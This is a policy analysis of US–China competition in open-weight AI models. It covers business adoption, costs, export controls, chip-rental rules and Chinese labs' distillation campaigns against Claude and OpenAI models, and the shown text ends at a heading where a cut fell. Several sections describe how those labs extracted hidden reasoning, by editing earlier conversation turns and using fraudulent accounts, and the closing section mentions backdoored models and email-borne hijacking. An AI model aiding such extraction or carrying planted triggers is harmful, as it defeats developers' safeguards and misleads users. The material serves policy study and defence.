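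In September 2026, the polling company Morning Consult surveyed 400 American business decision-makers for Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm. Chinese models received 89% of the companies' spending on open models, with Kimi alone receiving 61%, according to *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026), an article from the Chinese news site 观察者网. Meta's Llama, the most used Western open model, received 7%.

The 89% is a share of the open-model market, which is small. Open models accounted for 19% of the tokens companies used, up from 11% a year earlier. Companies paid an average of about $0.13 per million tokens for open models and $0.70 for closed ones. At those prices, every 100 million tokens included about $2.50 of spending on open models and $57 on closed ones. Open models therefore account for about 4% of spending, and Chinese ones for slightly less.

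Menlo is a large investor in Anthropic, and the website State of AI advises anyone using Menlo's numbers to mention this. The site also reports Menlo's estimate that Chinese open models made up only 1% of companies' use of models through APIs in 2025. If Chinese models' share of open-model tokens is close to their share of open-model spending, the figure is now about 17%. Growth that fast is possible, but the two surveys may have measured slightly different things.

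Ramp, which issues corporate cards and can see what its customers buy, found much narrower adoption. *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* reports that in June 2026, 5.8% of the businesses that spent anything on AI paid for a model-serving platform, which offers hundreds of models including Chinese ones, up from 4.5% in January. *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*, a later update by Ramp's economist, Kharazian, put the share at 6.4%, or 3.6% of all businesses on Ramp. Kharazian thinks the true figure for open models is lower, because the platforms also sell closed ones. It could also be higher, because the method doesn't count companies that run Qwen on their own servers or through one of the big clouds.

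| What was counted | Result | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads from the leading repository over a year (Bot Mutiny) | 41% Chinese | Whether anyone used the file |
| US companies' spending on open models, September 2026 (观察者网) | 89% Chinese | Closed models, which take most of the money |
| Businesses paying for a model-serving platform, June 2026 (Ramp) | 5.8% of those that buy AI | Models run in-house or on a big cloud |

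*美国企业支付开源模型费用89%流向中国* (吕, 2026) reported that users of OpenRouter, a marketplace for developers, sent more tokens to Chinese models than to American ones in the week to 1 November, for the 27th week in a row. These developers shop around on price, wherever they live.

Together, the figures suggest that a small minority of American businesses use Chinese models, some very heavily. Ramp's platform customers spent a median of $248 per employee on AI in June, about 23 times as much as the typical business that buys AI. Larger and more conventional companies were mostly still testing over the summer. Scott Likens, a senior AI engineer at the consultancy PwC, said in August that clients were constantly asking about open models but that he did not yet see them in use at scale (Kulp 2026, *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches*).

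Airbnb shows how hard it is to describe even one company's use of Chinese models. Its chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company was "relying a lot" on Qwen (quoted in Washington Examiner, *House GOP launches investigation into Airbnb over use of Chinese AI models*, 2026). A year later, with Congress investigating, Airbnb told Reuters that its AI "runs overwhelmingly on US-origin models". Both statements could be accurate if Airbnb's use changed, or if Airbnb was counting models and Chesky was thinking of workload.

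Airbnb told the House investigators that a customised Qwen model powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and that another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Airbnb says that using approved American providers for its Chinese models keeps "data and operations separate and protected". IANS reported that the House committees accepted that American hosting makes it much less likely that customers' data goes straight to China. American hosting does not settle how the model itself behaves.

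DoorDash told the committees it had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models in a "non-trivial" way. The company counted any family that had cost at least $5,000 to run, so all 25 together may have cost as little as $125,000.

### What a company saves

Airbnb's volume gives a realistic basis for a monthly bill, though the number of tokens per task is a guess. Suppose each exchange uses 10,000 tokens, because the model has to read the booking, the company's rules and the earlier messages, and each summary uses 4,000. Over 30 days:

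80,000 × 30 × 10,000 = 24 billion tokens

250,000 × 30 × 4,000 = 30 billion tokens

The total is 54 billion. The table uses average prices from Menlo's survey. These are the prices companies paid across large and small models, so they differ from any one model's list price.

| Type of model | Price per million tokens | Monthly bill |
|---|---|---|
| American closed model | $0.70 | $37,800 |
| Chinese open-weight model | $0.13 | $7,020 |
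| American open-weight model | Roughly $0.13 | Roughly $7,000 |

The third row is an estimate, because Menlo's average covers all open models and mostly reflects Chinese ones. It should be close for models of similar size. Anyone with the chips can host an open model, so competition pushes the price towards the cost of running the computers, which does not depend on where the developer is based. Most of the saving comes from the model being open, while Chinese developers add quality. In the latest independent ranking that the House chairs reviewed, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones.

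On these assumptions, Qwen saves a company like Airbnb about $370,000 a year, or about half a cent per exchange, which is trivial for a business with billions in revenue. If a human agent costs $6 per case, the saving disappears once Qwen hands agents one more case in every thousand than a closed model would. A company that would otherwise send everything to a top model like Fable would save much more, since the average for closed models includes many small, cheap ones. Even so, Airbnb probably values Qwen's speed and the freedom to retrain it at least as much as the price.

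The calculation is very different for a young company that sells little besides AI. A company whose coding tool uses a trillion tokens a month would pay $700,000 at the closed model's price and $130,000 at the open model's, a difference of almost $7 million a year. Kitson reported that Lindy, an AI start-up, had moved all its traffic to DeepSeek to cut costs. A ban would hurt companies like this most, and many of them compete with products from the laboratories that make closed models.

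A second comparison gives a similar ratio, with Claude costing about four and a half to five times as much as two Chinese models. PixelMind AI, a site relaying figures from CNBC, reported in May that running one standard set of test questions cost about $4,811 on Claude, $1,071 on DeepSeek and $948 on Kimi. This is a fairer test than price per token, because some models write far more than others to reach the same answer.

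Chinese models are as good as American ones at some jobs but not others. When Kimi K3 came out in July, it topped a ranking of models' ability to build web pages, with 1,679 points to Fable 5's 1,631, according to Zhang. Government testers found it well behind other frontier models at hacking. Most office work requires neither skill at that level. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) listed routine coding, summarising, data extraction and customer service as jobs that a cheaper system can do. Ali Ghodsi, who runs the data company Databricks, says many customers now send most of their work to a cheap Chinese model and only the hard cases to OpenAI or Anthropic.

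Menlo's figures allow a rough national estimate. Companies were sending about 2,900 trillion tokens a month to open models in September. If all of that use was American and Chinese models handled 89% of it, moving the Chinese models' share to closed models at average prices would cost about $18 billion a year. The actual cost would be much lower, because many companies would use less AI or switch to an American open model. For those that switched, the main loss would be in quality.

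That estimate leaves out the effect of competition on the prices everyone else pays. By the end of August, OpenAI had announced price cuts of 80% and 20% on two of its GPT-5.6 models, and Anthropic had dropped a planned increase for Sonnet 5. Liu (2026), in *China’s AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices*, attributes these decisions to Chinese competition. Earlier in the summer, Ramp had pointed to the absence of broad price cuts as a sign that the American laboratories were not losing much business. The cuts weaken that argument, though OpenAI and Anthropic also compete with each other, and the cost of running a model falls every year anyway. If Liu is even partly right, a ban would raise prices even for companies that have never used a Chinese model.

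### What American limits cost abroad

A control on American models that covered only China would cost the leading American developers almost nothing in sales, because they already refuse to sell there. The June order, by contrast, covered every foreigner. Kevin Bankston, of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, called it "how you crash the U.S. AI market" in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). But the market did not crash, and in Ramp's figures for June, the share of businesses paying Anthropic rose 1.4 percentage points to 42.4%, even though the company's best public model was unavailable for more than half the month.

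Those are American customers, and foreign ones have more reason to be nervous. A German manufacturer now knows that an official in Washington can order an American company to cut it off almost without warning. Using a Chinese developer's API instead would send its data to China. It can avoid both problems by downloading open weights and running them in Frankfurt, and the best open weights are mostly Chinese. Thomson Reuters, a Canadian company, already runs a retrained Qwen on its own infrastructure.

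The logic is sound, but there is little evidence yet that many customers have acted on it. The Chinese lead on OpenRouter began in late April, about six weeks before the June order, so price and quality must explain most of it. The most systematic study of third countries, by Austin Horng-En Wang and Kyle Siler-Evans of the RAND Corporation, tracked visits to seven American and 13 Chinese AI websites from 135 countries. Its data stop in May 2025. Conversable Economist's *US-China Competition for AI Markets* (2026) also notes that web traffic misses organisations that download a model and run it, and a customer worried about US restrictions would do just that.

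Limits on American open models would probably reduce American influence abroad more than limits on closed ones. An opinion article in the Washington Examiner argues that licensing rules and liability for American open releases would lead the world to use Chinese open models instead. Foreign developers would keep downloading the best models available and build their tools and technical habits around them. The administration has not adopted such limits, although officials have considered including open models in the unpublished framework.

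### What Beijing would give up

China's October draft would cost Chinese developers little in direct sales, because it does not restrict apps or APIs. They would lose sales of private installations of unpublished models.

Stricter limits, like the curbs on downloads that officials discussed in July, would do more damage, although the lost revenue might be small. Airbnb and DoorDash told the House committees that they had never paid a Chinese developer. When American companies spend money on Kimi or Qwen, much of it goes to the American cloud company that runs the model, so headlines saying that 89% of the bill goes to China are misleading.

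Chinese developers also benefit in other ways from foreign use of their models. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission says wide adoption leads to improvements, which lead to more adoption, and it counted over 100,000 models derived from Qwen by March. Foreign hosts also run the models on chips that Chinese developers lack. Two days after Kimi K3 came out, Moonshot had to suspend new subscriptions because demand had overwhelmed its computers, according to a Global Times headline. Once the weights were public, cloud companies around the world could serve those customers. If Beijing allowed access only through developers' own services, Moonshot would have to serve all of them itself.

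Developers would also lose a future source of income. Osaji (2026), in *China Is Running a Different AI Race*, notes that open models are hard to make money from because customers can run them without the developer. Some Chinese developers have begun asking large commercial users for separate agreements. Companies would hesitate to sign these agreements, or to build products on a model at all, if the next version might need a permit from the commerce ministry.

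### Do low prices buy dependence?

The House chairs respond that the low prices are a trap, because customers save money now and later find that they can't leave. This resembles what economists call predatory pricing, in which a firm sells below cost until its rivals give up and then raises prices. The strategy works only if customers find it hard to switch and the rivals can't come back.

A downloaded model is poorly suited to the scheme because its developer can't raise the price of a copy that someone already has, and competition among hosts keeps running costs low. The best evidence on switching comes from DoorDash, which told the committees that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could move most other uses almost immediately. DoorDash had a motive to make switching sound easy, though the six-month figure suggests it wasn't just saying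 what would look best.

Most users also keep another supplier. Ramp found that 96.4% of businesses on model-serving platforms also paid OpenAI or Anthropic. A company that has retrained a Chinese model on its own data is more committed, but only about 10% of AI developers in Menlo's survey did such retraining.

The closed American laboratories also show no sign of leaving the market and letting Beijing set prices, though low Chinese prices may have reduced their margins. In Menlo's survey, the share of companies' AI spending that went to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google rose from 50% to 69% in a year, while total spending grew from $33 billion to $177 billion.

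The chairs' argument is much stronger for open models. Llama's 7% is low for the most popular Western open model, and a developer that gives its model away finds it hard to fund the next one when a rival with state support is doing the same. If American developers stopped making open models, companies and researchers who need open weights would depend on China for every new version, and a new competitor would need a lot of time and money to catch up. Axios reported growing investor interest in an American open model as powerful as the Chinese ones.

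A ban is an awkward remedy for this because it would remove the best available base before an American replacement exists. It would also create a protected market for a replacement, which might attract the money to build one. Nobody knows how long that would take, and start-ups would pay the higher prices until then.

### Retaliation

The Chinese embassy responded to the disclosure plan by promising to "resolutely safeguard" Chinese businesses' rights, but did not say how. The leading American developers have almost no sales in mainland China to lose, so Beijing could hardly respond in kind and would have to target something else. During the 2025 tariff dispute, it restricted exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for motors and electronics, and American factories quickly felt the effect.

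Apple is an obvious target, because its planned Qwen-based features in China need official approval. Beijing could delay the approval and give a technical reason.

Withholding Chinese models from Americans would be a strange way to retaliate against a US ban on them, because it would achieve much of what Washington wanted from the ban. The threat is stronger while access stays open and American companies keep building on new Chinese releases. The House chairs and the supporters of openness could agree on this narrow point. Wider use makes a cut-off more painful for Americans, which gives Beijing some leverage, but it also means Chinese developers would lose more if access ended.

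Some Chinese experts told the Global Times that a comprehensive blockade would sever technological ties and cost the American government and market more than they could afford. No American proposal goes nearly that far. A measure confined to federal systems would probably draw little more than a statement from the Chinese embassy, but Beijing would find it much harder to ignore sanctions on Alibaba, which also runs a huge retail business.

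### Agreed limits

The two governments talk to each other about AI. Osaji noted that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had confirmed AI would come up when President Trump hosted President Xi in September 2026. AsiaOne reported in October that in September the two countries had set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. They had already agreed that humans should stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

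An incident channel is useful when something has gone wrong and each side might suspect the other. If an AI agent running on Chinese weights hacked an American hospital, officials could ask Beijing what it knew before assuming a state attack. As far as is publicly known, the channel gives neither government a say over which models the other exports, buys or bans. The dialogue has evidently not stopped either side from planning restrictions. China published its draft export controls within weeks of the channel's creation, and American officials were discussing the disclosure plan a month later.

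A narrower agreement might be possible. Both governments say they fear AI that writes malicious code, and both would prefer to keep it from criminals. They could each agree to test their developers' most capable open models for hacking ability before release, and to hold back any that are too capable. Sacks's objection would then be much weaker, because the same test would apply to Moonshot and Meta. Compliance would be hard to check, because neither government would want to show the other how well its models break into computers. Each would also suspect the other of keeping the withheld models for its own intelligence services.

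Advance notice would be much easier to agree on, because no one would have to reveal what a model can do. Each government could promise to warn the other and the affected companies before changing its rules on access. Anthropic had about an hour and a half of notice in June, and Chinese exporters had no notice of the duty to register in October.

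## Does cutting access to American models slow Chinese developers?

The case for keeping American models from Chinese users depends heavily on how long American defenders can keep their lead. Chinese developers are building strong models of their own, so a ban on Chinese customers can't preserve that lead by itself. But it would make the lead last longer if those developers learn a lot from American models, because losing access would delay their work. If they learn little, a ban only stops Chinese users from running American models, and the burden on customers elsewhere is harder to justify.

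People disagree about how much a few extra months matter. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a research note from December 2026, traces the disagreement to differing views of recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build the next generation of AI. Anthropic and many supporters of tight controls think this could soon give the leader a decisive advantage, so even a short delay to Chinese developers would matter enormously. Jensen Huang of Nvidia and others see it as another step in ordinary progress, in which case a three-month delay would only leave a rival three months behind.

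### What a model's answers can teach

Developers today usually distill a stronger model by sending it many prompts, saving the replies, discarding the bad ones and training their own model to write similar text. The term had a more exact meaning in a 2015 paper by Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean, in which a student model learned the probabilities that a teacher model gave to its possible outputs, such as 70% for one word and 20% for another. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* points out that customers of a hosted model don't get the information needed for this.

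Replies are most useful for training another model when they include the reasoning, the steps a model writes out before it answers. If a model writes ten pages while looking for a bug and then changes one line of code, another model can learn very little from that line alone, because the guesses, tests and dead ends that led to it are in the ten pages. American developers therefore hide the raw reasoning or show only a summary, and most of the recent campaigns tried to recover the hidden text.

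A stronger model can also do some of the developer's work, such as grading a weaker model's answers, cleaning up training data and writing practice problems. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Alibaba used Claude to help build its training infrastructure and to research model designs. A company that lost access to Claude would lose this help too, though it could presumably give much of the work to its own models.

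Other parts of building a good model don't transfer this way. In reinforcement learning, a model practises on problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. The model has to produce these attempts itself, which takes most of the computing, so another model's answers can't replace them. Copying is also unreliable, because answers from a particular teacher model sometimes make the student model worse. But a student can also overtake its teacher. Interconnects describes a time when Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was ahead of the larger Opus, largely because Sonnet had learned from internal versions of Opus.

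### What the American side alleges

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of drawing over 16 million exchanges (prompts and their replies) from Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*). It attributed more than 13 million of these to MiniMax and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. According to Uren's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (2026), Anthropic wrote to members of Congress in June about Alibaba, for which it counted 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June.

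The September figures were much larger. The daily averages below are simple divisions of Anthropic's totals.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | About 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | About 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | About 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | About 200,000 |
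| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | About 20,000 |

These add up to about 190 million exchanges, but not all of them were for training. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers as if their own models had written them. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts in one ten-day period, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. Developers can also get Claude's answers without querying it themselves. By Anthropic's account, SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, and MiniMax set up a shell company that resold access to American models, apparently to collect customers' prompts and the answers they received.

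OpenAI made a narrower accusation in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, which describes attempts since early July to extract its models' hidden reasoning. The company logged 16,000 such requests across 4,000 accounts, according to *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* (Downing, 2026). OpenAI linked part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot, but *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) noted that the company offered no hard evidence.

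Anthropic has disclosed more about how it identified the companies. It compared internet addresses, payment methods and the technical data attached to requests, and other companies that had seen the same actors sometimes confirmed its findings. In the February cases, it traced DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's traffic to the public profiles of senior staff. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. These details are consistent with a real investigation, but outsiders can't check them without the underlying records.

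In its April 2026 memo on distillation, the White House promised to share information with companies, help them develop good defences and "explore" ways to hold foreign actors accountable. Uren was unimpressed that the government had committed to exploring measures rather than taking any.

In November, the House chairs made the strongest claim, concluding that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models. The House Homeland Security Committee cites federal investigations that found proxy networks and fraudulent accounts. But the committees also consulted American frontier developers, so the chairs' conclusion and the companies' accusations may be based partly on the same evidence.

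### The replies, and the accusers' interests

Moonshot has disputed that distillation explains Kimi K3's performance. It credits its own changes to the model's architecture, according to Radar Digital's *US restrictions delay Z.ai and Moonshot AI models* (2026). Moonshot could be right even if Anthropic's count of 23 million exchanges is accurate, because most of its progress may still come from better engineering. Neither Z.ai nor Moonshot immediately responded when Reuters asked about their delayed models in November.

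Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the developers they accuse of distillation. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* reports critics' complaints that Anthropic is using the accusations to win tighter regulation of its Chinese rivals, and that it is hypocritical to object when AI developers commonly train on other people's copyrighted work. The companies' self-interest matters here because a company that wants its rivals punished has a reason to exaggerate how much they took and how much it helped them. The charge of hypocrisy may be fair, but it has no bearing on whether distillation works.

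Some of Anthropic's claims are easier to believe because they embarrass it. For example, it has admitted that a company it bans reached its models nearly three million times a day at the peak. If Anthropic were inventing this, I'd expect it to claim that its defences had worked better.

### How much does distillation contribute?

The best independent estimate for the February accusations comes from Interconnects, whose author worked on the American open model Olmo 3. Assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, Interconnects estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax had together collected 150 to 400 billion tokens. Olmo 3's example answers for this stage of training came to 20 billion tokens, so that amount was large enough to improve a model meaningfully. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have had a negligible effect.

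Even so, Interconnects doubted that distillation was crucial to how well these companies train their models, or that anyone could easily convert it into months of progress. It pointed to their open research, which shows they are very good at reinforcement learning despite having few chips.

That judgement needs updating, because the amounts have grown so much. In two weeks of July, DeepSeek made about 80 times as many exchanges as Anthropic had reported in February. The same assumption about length gives this range for Alibaba:

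151 million × 10,000 tokens ≈ 1.5 trillion tokens

151 million × 25,000 tokens ≈ 3.8 trillion tokens

The lower figure is 75 times the size of Olmo 3's set. But a developer gains less from each additional example once it has plenty, and some of Alibaba's exchanges were for ordinary engineering work. Anthropic says its own experiments produced significant gains from fewer exchanges than these companies collected, which suggests that the companies collected many more than they needed.

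The most direct estimate comes from DeepSeek researchers, who reckoned in October that they were three to six months behind the best American models and would be nine months behind without any distillation, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026). By that estimate, distillation keeps them three to six months closer. The figure is second-hand and nobody has published the reasoning behind it, so it is only a rough guide. It is still more useful than the House chairs' word "much", and it comes from people with no obvious reason to flatter American models. If it is about right, Chinese developers would remain close behind without distillation, but defenders' head start could double.

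### The safeguards of October 2026

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) reports early evidence that new methods have cut the data collected by distillers by about 90 to 99%. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) specifies that this figure refers to reasoning tokens, the most valuable part of the data.

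Zhou describes three kinds of change at Anthropic. The company stopped users from editing earlier parts of a conversation, which attackers had done to make Claude reveal its reasoning, and kept older models from reading newer models' reasoning. It also built a two-stage system to detect bulk extraction, with a false-positive rate below 0.1%. Finally, it made extraction more expensive by cutting suspects' quotas, closing tens of thousands of accounts and charging for some malicious requests that return nothing useful.

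Restrictions affect honest customers too. Anthropic warns on its support pages that customers may need to adjust software that rewrites earlier parts of a conversation, for example to shorten it. The company also loses the money that distillers were paying it.

OpenAI reported an even sharper improvement on 20 November. In its own tests, attempts to extract hidden reasoning from earlier conversations succeeded 54% of the time on average against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Radar Digital. Neither company's figure shows how much worse a Chinese model becomes as a result. If Alibaba's exchanges had fallen by 90%, it would still have collected about 15 million in three months, more than MiniMax took in the campaign that alarmed Anthropic in February. A 99% cut would have left it with 1.5 million, which might have been a serious setback. The safeguards also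 do less to protect final answers, which every paying customer must be able to read.

Distillers can move to a less protected model. Anthropic says Zhipu tried to copy Fable's hacking skills before releasing GLM 5.3, gave up because of the safeguards, and switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model. After the autumn changes, Moonshot began distilling Google's and Meta's models instead, according to a Reuters source cited in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026). For this reason, Anthropic has asked other American companies to adopt similar defences.

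None of these safeguards needed an export control. Anthropic's terms already barred Chinese companies when the campaigns took place, so a law against serving them would have banned what Anthropic was already trying to prevent. The June order was even less suited to the problem, because it covered Fable and Mythos, while nearly all the exchanges that Anthropic counted were with Opus models, which stayed on sale. Uren thinks an order of that kind would probably have prevented distillation of the models it covered, if only by keeping everyone off them. A law could also add penalties for the companies behind the fake accounts. Uren considers that a more promising deterrent but doubts that the administration would risk a quarrel with Beijing.

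### The late models

On 26 November, Reuters reported that Z.ai had fallen behind schedule and that Moonshot might too. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, that month. One person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.ai then hoped to finish the model by the end of the year, but the person said new American limits on computing could delay the release until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

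Moonshot's Kimi K4 was not yet late, although headlines grouped it with the delayed models. Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. On that schedule, the next major model would be due in January 2027. Moonshot's sources said the interval could stretch from six months to a year or more if the company lost all its overseas computing, which would put K4 in the middle of 2027. That forecast concerns access to chips, not access to American models. A person familiar with the company said the safeguards had slowed its work, but did not say by how many months.

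The GLM-5.5 delay is therefore the better evidence that losing access to American models slows a Chinese developer. The computing rule took effect on 19 November, too late to explain much of a missed November release, although Z.ai may have lost some capacity earlier as suppliers prepared for it. But only one anonymous person attributed the delay to lost access, and only "partly". Large models are often late for ordinary reasons, and American restrictions are a convenient excuse. Still, few people at a Chinese company would want to tell Reuters that their flagship model depended on copying Claude, which makes the claim somewhat more credible.

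Z.ai did release another model, GLM-5.4, on 23 November. It builds on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, and the company says a new design lets it match models with two to three trillion. If independent tests confirm this, the delay to GLM-5.5 will have done Z.ai's customers little harm.

### The rule on rented chips

Chinese developers had been getting around American chip controls by renting Nvidia chips in data centres in third countries, such as Malaysia, and using them over the internet. According to a report in The Information, cited in KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026), chips abroad were decisive for building Kimi K3.

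The November BIS rule is meant to end this. A company that supplies American chips to a data centre abroad now needs a licence if the centre provides Chinese firms with more computing power than about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, or 330 of the newer B200s. Companies from other embargoed countries count towards the limit too. Operators that already provide such services have 90 days, until about mid-February 2027, to get permission. The rule also requires licences to export certain advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, with exceptions for companies that meet specific conditions.

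By a rough estimate, 750 chips provide little computing power. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations per second, and a developer might get 40% of that in a real training run.

750 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 3 × 10^17 operations per second

Moonshot needed roughly 3 × 10^24 operations for the main training run of Kimi K2, a 2025 model. Repeating that run would occupy all the chips for about 116 days, leaving none for experiments or reinforcement learning. A run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in China's draft export controls, would take more than ten years.

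Moonshot is very vulnerable because it trains its models on rented computers abroad. The News International reported that it recently cancelled a $150 million deal for Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. Moonshot has been looking for computing capacity in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. Z.ai has partly switched on its own data centre, which uses Chinese chips.

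Rhodium Group has estimated how much American chip policy could matter over the next few years. It compares the AI computing power installed in the United States with the total available to Chinese firms, at home or abroad, under two scenarios. In the looser one, President Trump lets Chinese firms rent computing power from the big American cloud companies. In the tighter one, Washington enforces its limits on renting, stops chip smuggling and withdraws licences to sell Nvidia's H200 chips to China.

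| American policy | US computing power relative to China's, 2027 | 2030, if China's chip output grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Tighter | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

In Rhodium's scenarios for 2027, the ratio of American to Chinese computing power is 7 under the looser policy and 12 under the tighter one. With American computing power held constant, Chinese firms would have about 40% less computing power under the tighter policy. A change that large could easily delay a new model by months, with or without distillation. Rhodium thinks a muddled policy between the two scenarios is most likely. Its ratios also include the computers that answer customers' questions, so they are only a rough guide to how much computing power any one laboratory can use for training.

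Chip limits and distillation also affect each other. Interconnects describes distillation as a shortcut to more computing, because a developer short of chips can have an American company's computers generate its training data. A developer with plenty of chips could produce more of that data itself. Losing access to Claude therefore hurts more when chips are scarce, and the November rule may make the October safeguards more effective. In February, Interconnects said that limiting chip sales would have far more impact than trying to stop distillation, and that distillation was almost impossible to stop completely.

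### How far behind are Chinese models?

The gap between American and Chinese models can be measured in scores or in time. The gap in time is how long ago an American model first did as well as the best Chinese model does today. If the best Chinese model scores 80 in October and an American model first scored 80 in June, the gap is four months.

| Estimate | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
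| DeepSeek researchers, October 2026 (The News International) | DeepSeek's models with the best American ones, by the researchers' own judgement | 3 to 6 months behind |
| American developer, September 2026 (House Homeland Security Committee) | Zhipu's newest open model with Claude Mythos Preview at building exploits | About 5 months behind |
| Rhodium analysts, August 2026 | China's AI models as a whole with those of the G7 and its partners | "At parity" |

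The parity rating comes from *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). The paper rates each layer of the industry, from raw materials to apps, and finds the G7 countries and their partners dominant in chips and cloud computing. Two countries can receive equal ratings on a scale that broad when one is a few months behind, because the two are equal for most customers. At the other extreme, some Chinese founders described a two-year gap and blamed it on their chip shortage.

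Results also vary by skill. In July, Kimi K3 was strong at web design but weaker at hacking. The five months in the table are the time between Anthropic withholding Mythos Preview from general release and the September report on Zhipu's model. The House chairs concluded from that report that nobody should still assume a safe six-month lead in cybersecurity. The National Institute of Standards and Technology also found Zhipu's model to be the most capable open-weight model so far at cyber tasks.

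Public comparisons can make Chinese developers look closer to American ones than they are. Interconnects says the Chinese developers' approach to benchmarks has this effect, because they need good scores to get noticed. American laboratories also have unreleased models, and Anthropic must have had Mythos Preview for some time before giving it to partners in April. Relayed requests are a newer problem. If a developer quietly sends some of its customers' questions to Claude, a test of its hosted service may partly test Claude. Testers can avoid this by downloading the weights and running the model themselves.

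A gap measured in time also grows by a day every day until the next Chinese release. A developer that is three months behind on release day and releases a major model every six months will be nine months behind just before its next release, even if nothing has slowed it down. DeepSeek's researchers predicted that the lag would also be nine months without distillation. The national gap varies less, because several Chinese companies release models at different times, but a wider gap in a single quarter would still be weak evidence of a slowdown.

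### What would show that denial works

The clearest evidence that losing access to American models slows Chinese developers would be a gap between the two countries' models that widened after the cutoff while Chinese computing power stayed the same. Events in the autumn of 2026 made that nearly impossible to test. Anthropic announced its safeguards 38 days before the chip rule took effect, and OpenAI published its best results the day after. Meanwhile, Moonshot had found other models to copy. Developers also keep the exchanges they have already collected, so the next few Chinese models can still benefit from those recorded in the summer.

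Comparing Z.ai with Moonshot may help separate the effects of losing distillation from those of the chip rule. Both companies face the new safeguards, but Moonshot depends much more on rented chips abroad. The loss of distillation would be a likely cause if Z.ai fell further behind even as its own data centre grew, while the chip rule would be the better explanation if only Moonshot fell behind. The comparison is imperfect because Reuters' source expected the chip rule to delay Z.ai's GLM-5.5 as well, and Chinese chips may be harder to train on than Nvidia's.

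The skills that fall behind would also help show whether lost access or a shortage of chips is slowing Chinese developers. Distillers mostly targeted reasoning, coding and long tasks that use software tools, so losing access to American models should hurt those skills first, whereas a chip shortage should hold back nearly all skills. If the gap between American and Chinese models stayed the same for a year, that would be evidence against the idea that cutting access slows Chinese developers, but only if the safeguards had kept extraction low throughout. At present, the only public evidence that they have is the American companies' own statements.

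## How risky is it to run a Chinese open-weight model?

Airbnb runs its Chinese models on computers in the United States, so the case for restricting such use depends on what a model can do there. Critics often conflate four risks: the developer may collect users' data, the model's answers may follow Beijing's politics, an attacker may be able to use the model to cause harm, and someone may have trained it to misbehave when its input contains a hidden signal. Only the data risk mostly goes away when an American company downloads the weights and runs them itself.

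| Risk | Example | Once an American company runs the weights itself |
|---|---|---|
| Data sent to China | A customer's messages reach the developer's servers | Mostly gone |
| Political slant | A summary of the news leaves out detentions in Xinjiang | Remains, though retraining can reduce it |
| Weak resistance to misuse or hijacking | An email tricks the model into revealing customer records | Remains, though the company can add filters |
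| Planted behaviour | The model writes flawed code when a prompt contains a certain phrase | Remains, and may survive retraining |

### Where the data goes

The House China Select Committee's *DeepSeek Unmasked* concluded in 2025 that DeepSeek sends Americans' data to China through infrastructure connected to a company that the US government has designated a Chinese military company. That is a good reason to keep DeepSeek's app off a work phone, but it doesn't apply to a downloaded copy of the model, because the weights are a file of numbers and can't send data anywhere.

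The software around a model's weights can send data out, although the weights alone cannot. Some older file formats let a model file carry program code that runs as soon as someone loads it, so a careful company uses a format that holds only numbers. Agents are a bigger risk because their owners give them tools such as email and web browsers, which an agent can use to send out secrets. A firewall that allows only approved connections deals with most of this, and the company would need one for an American model too.

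### Jailbreaks and hijacking

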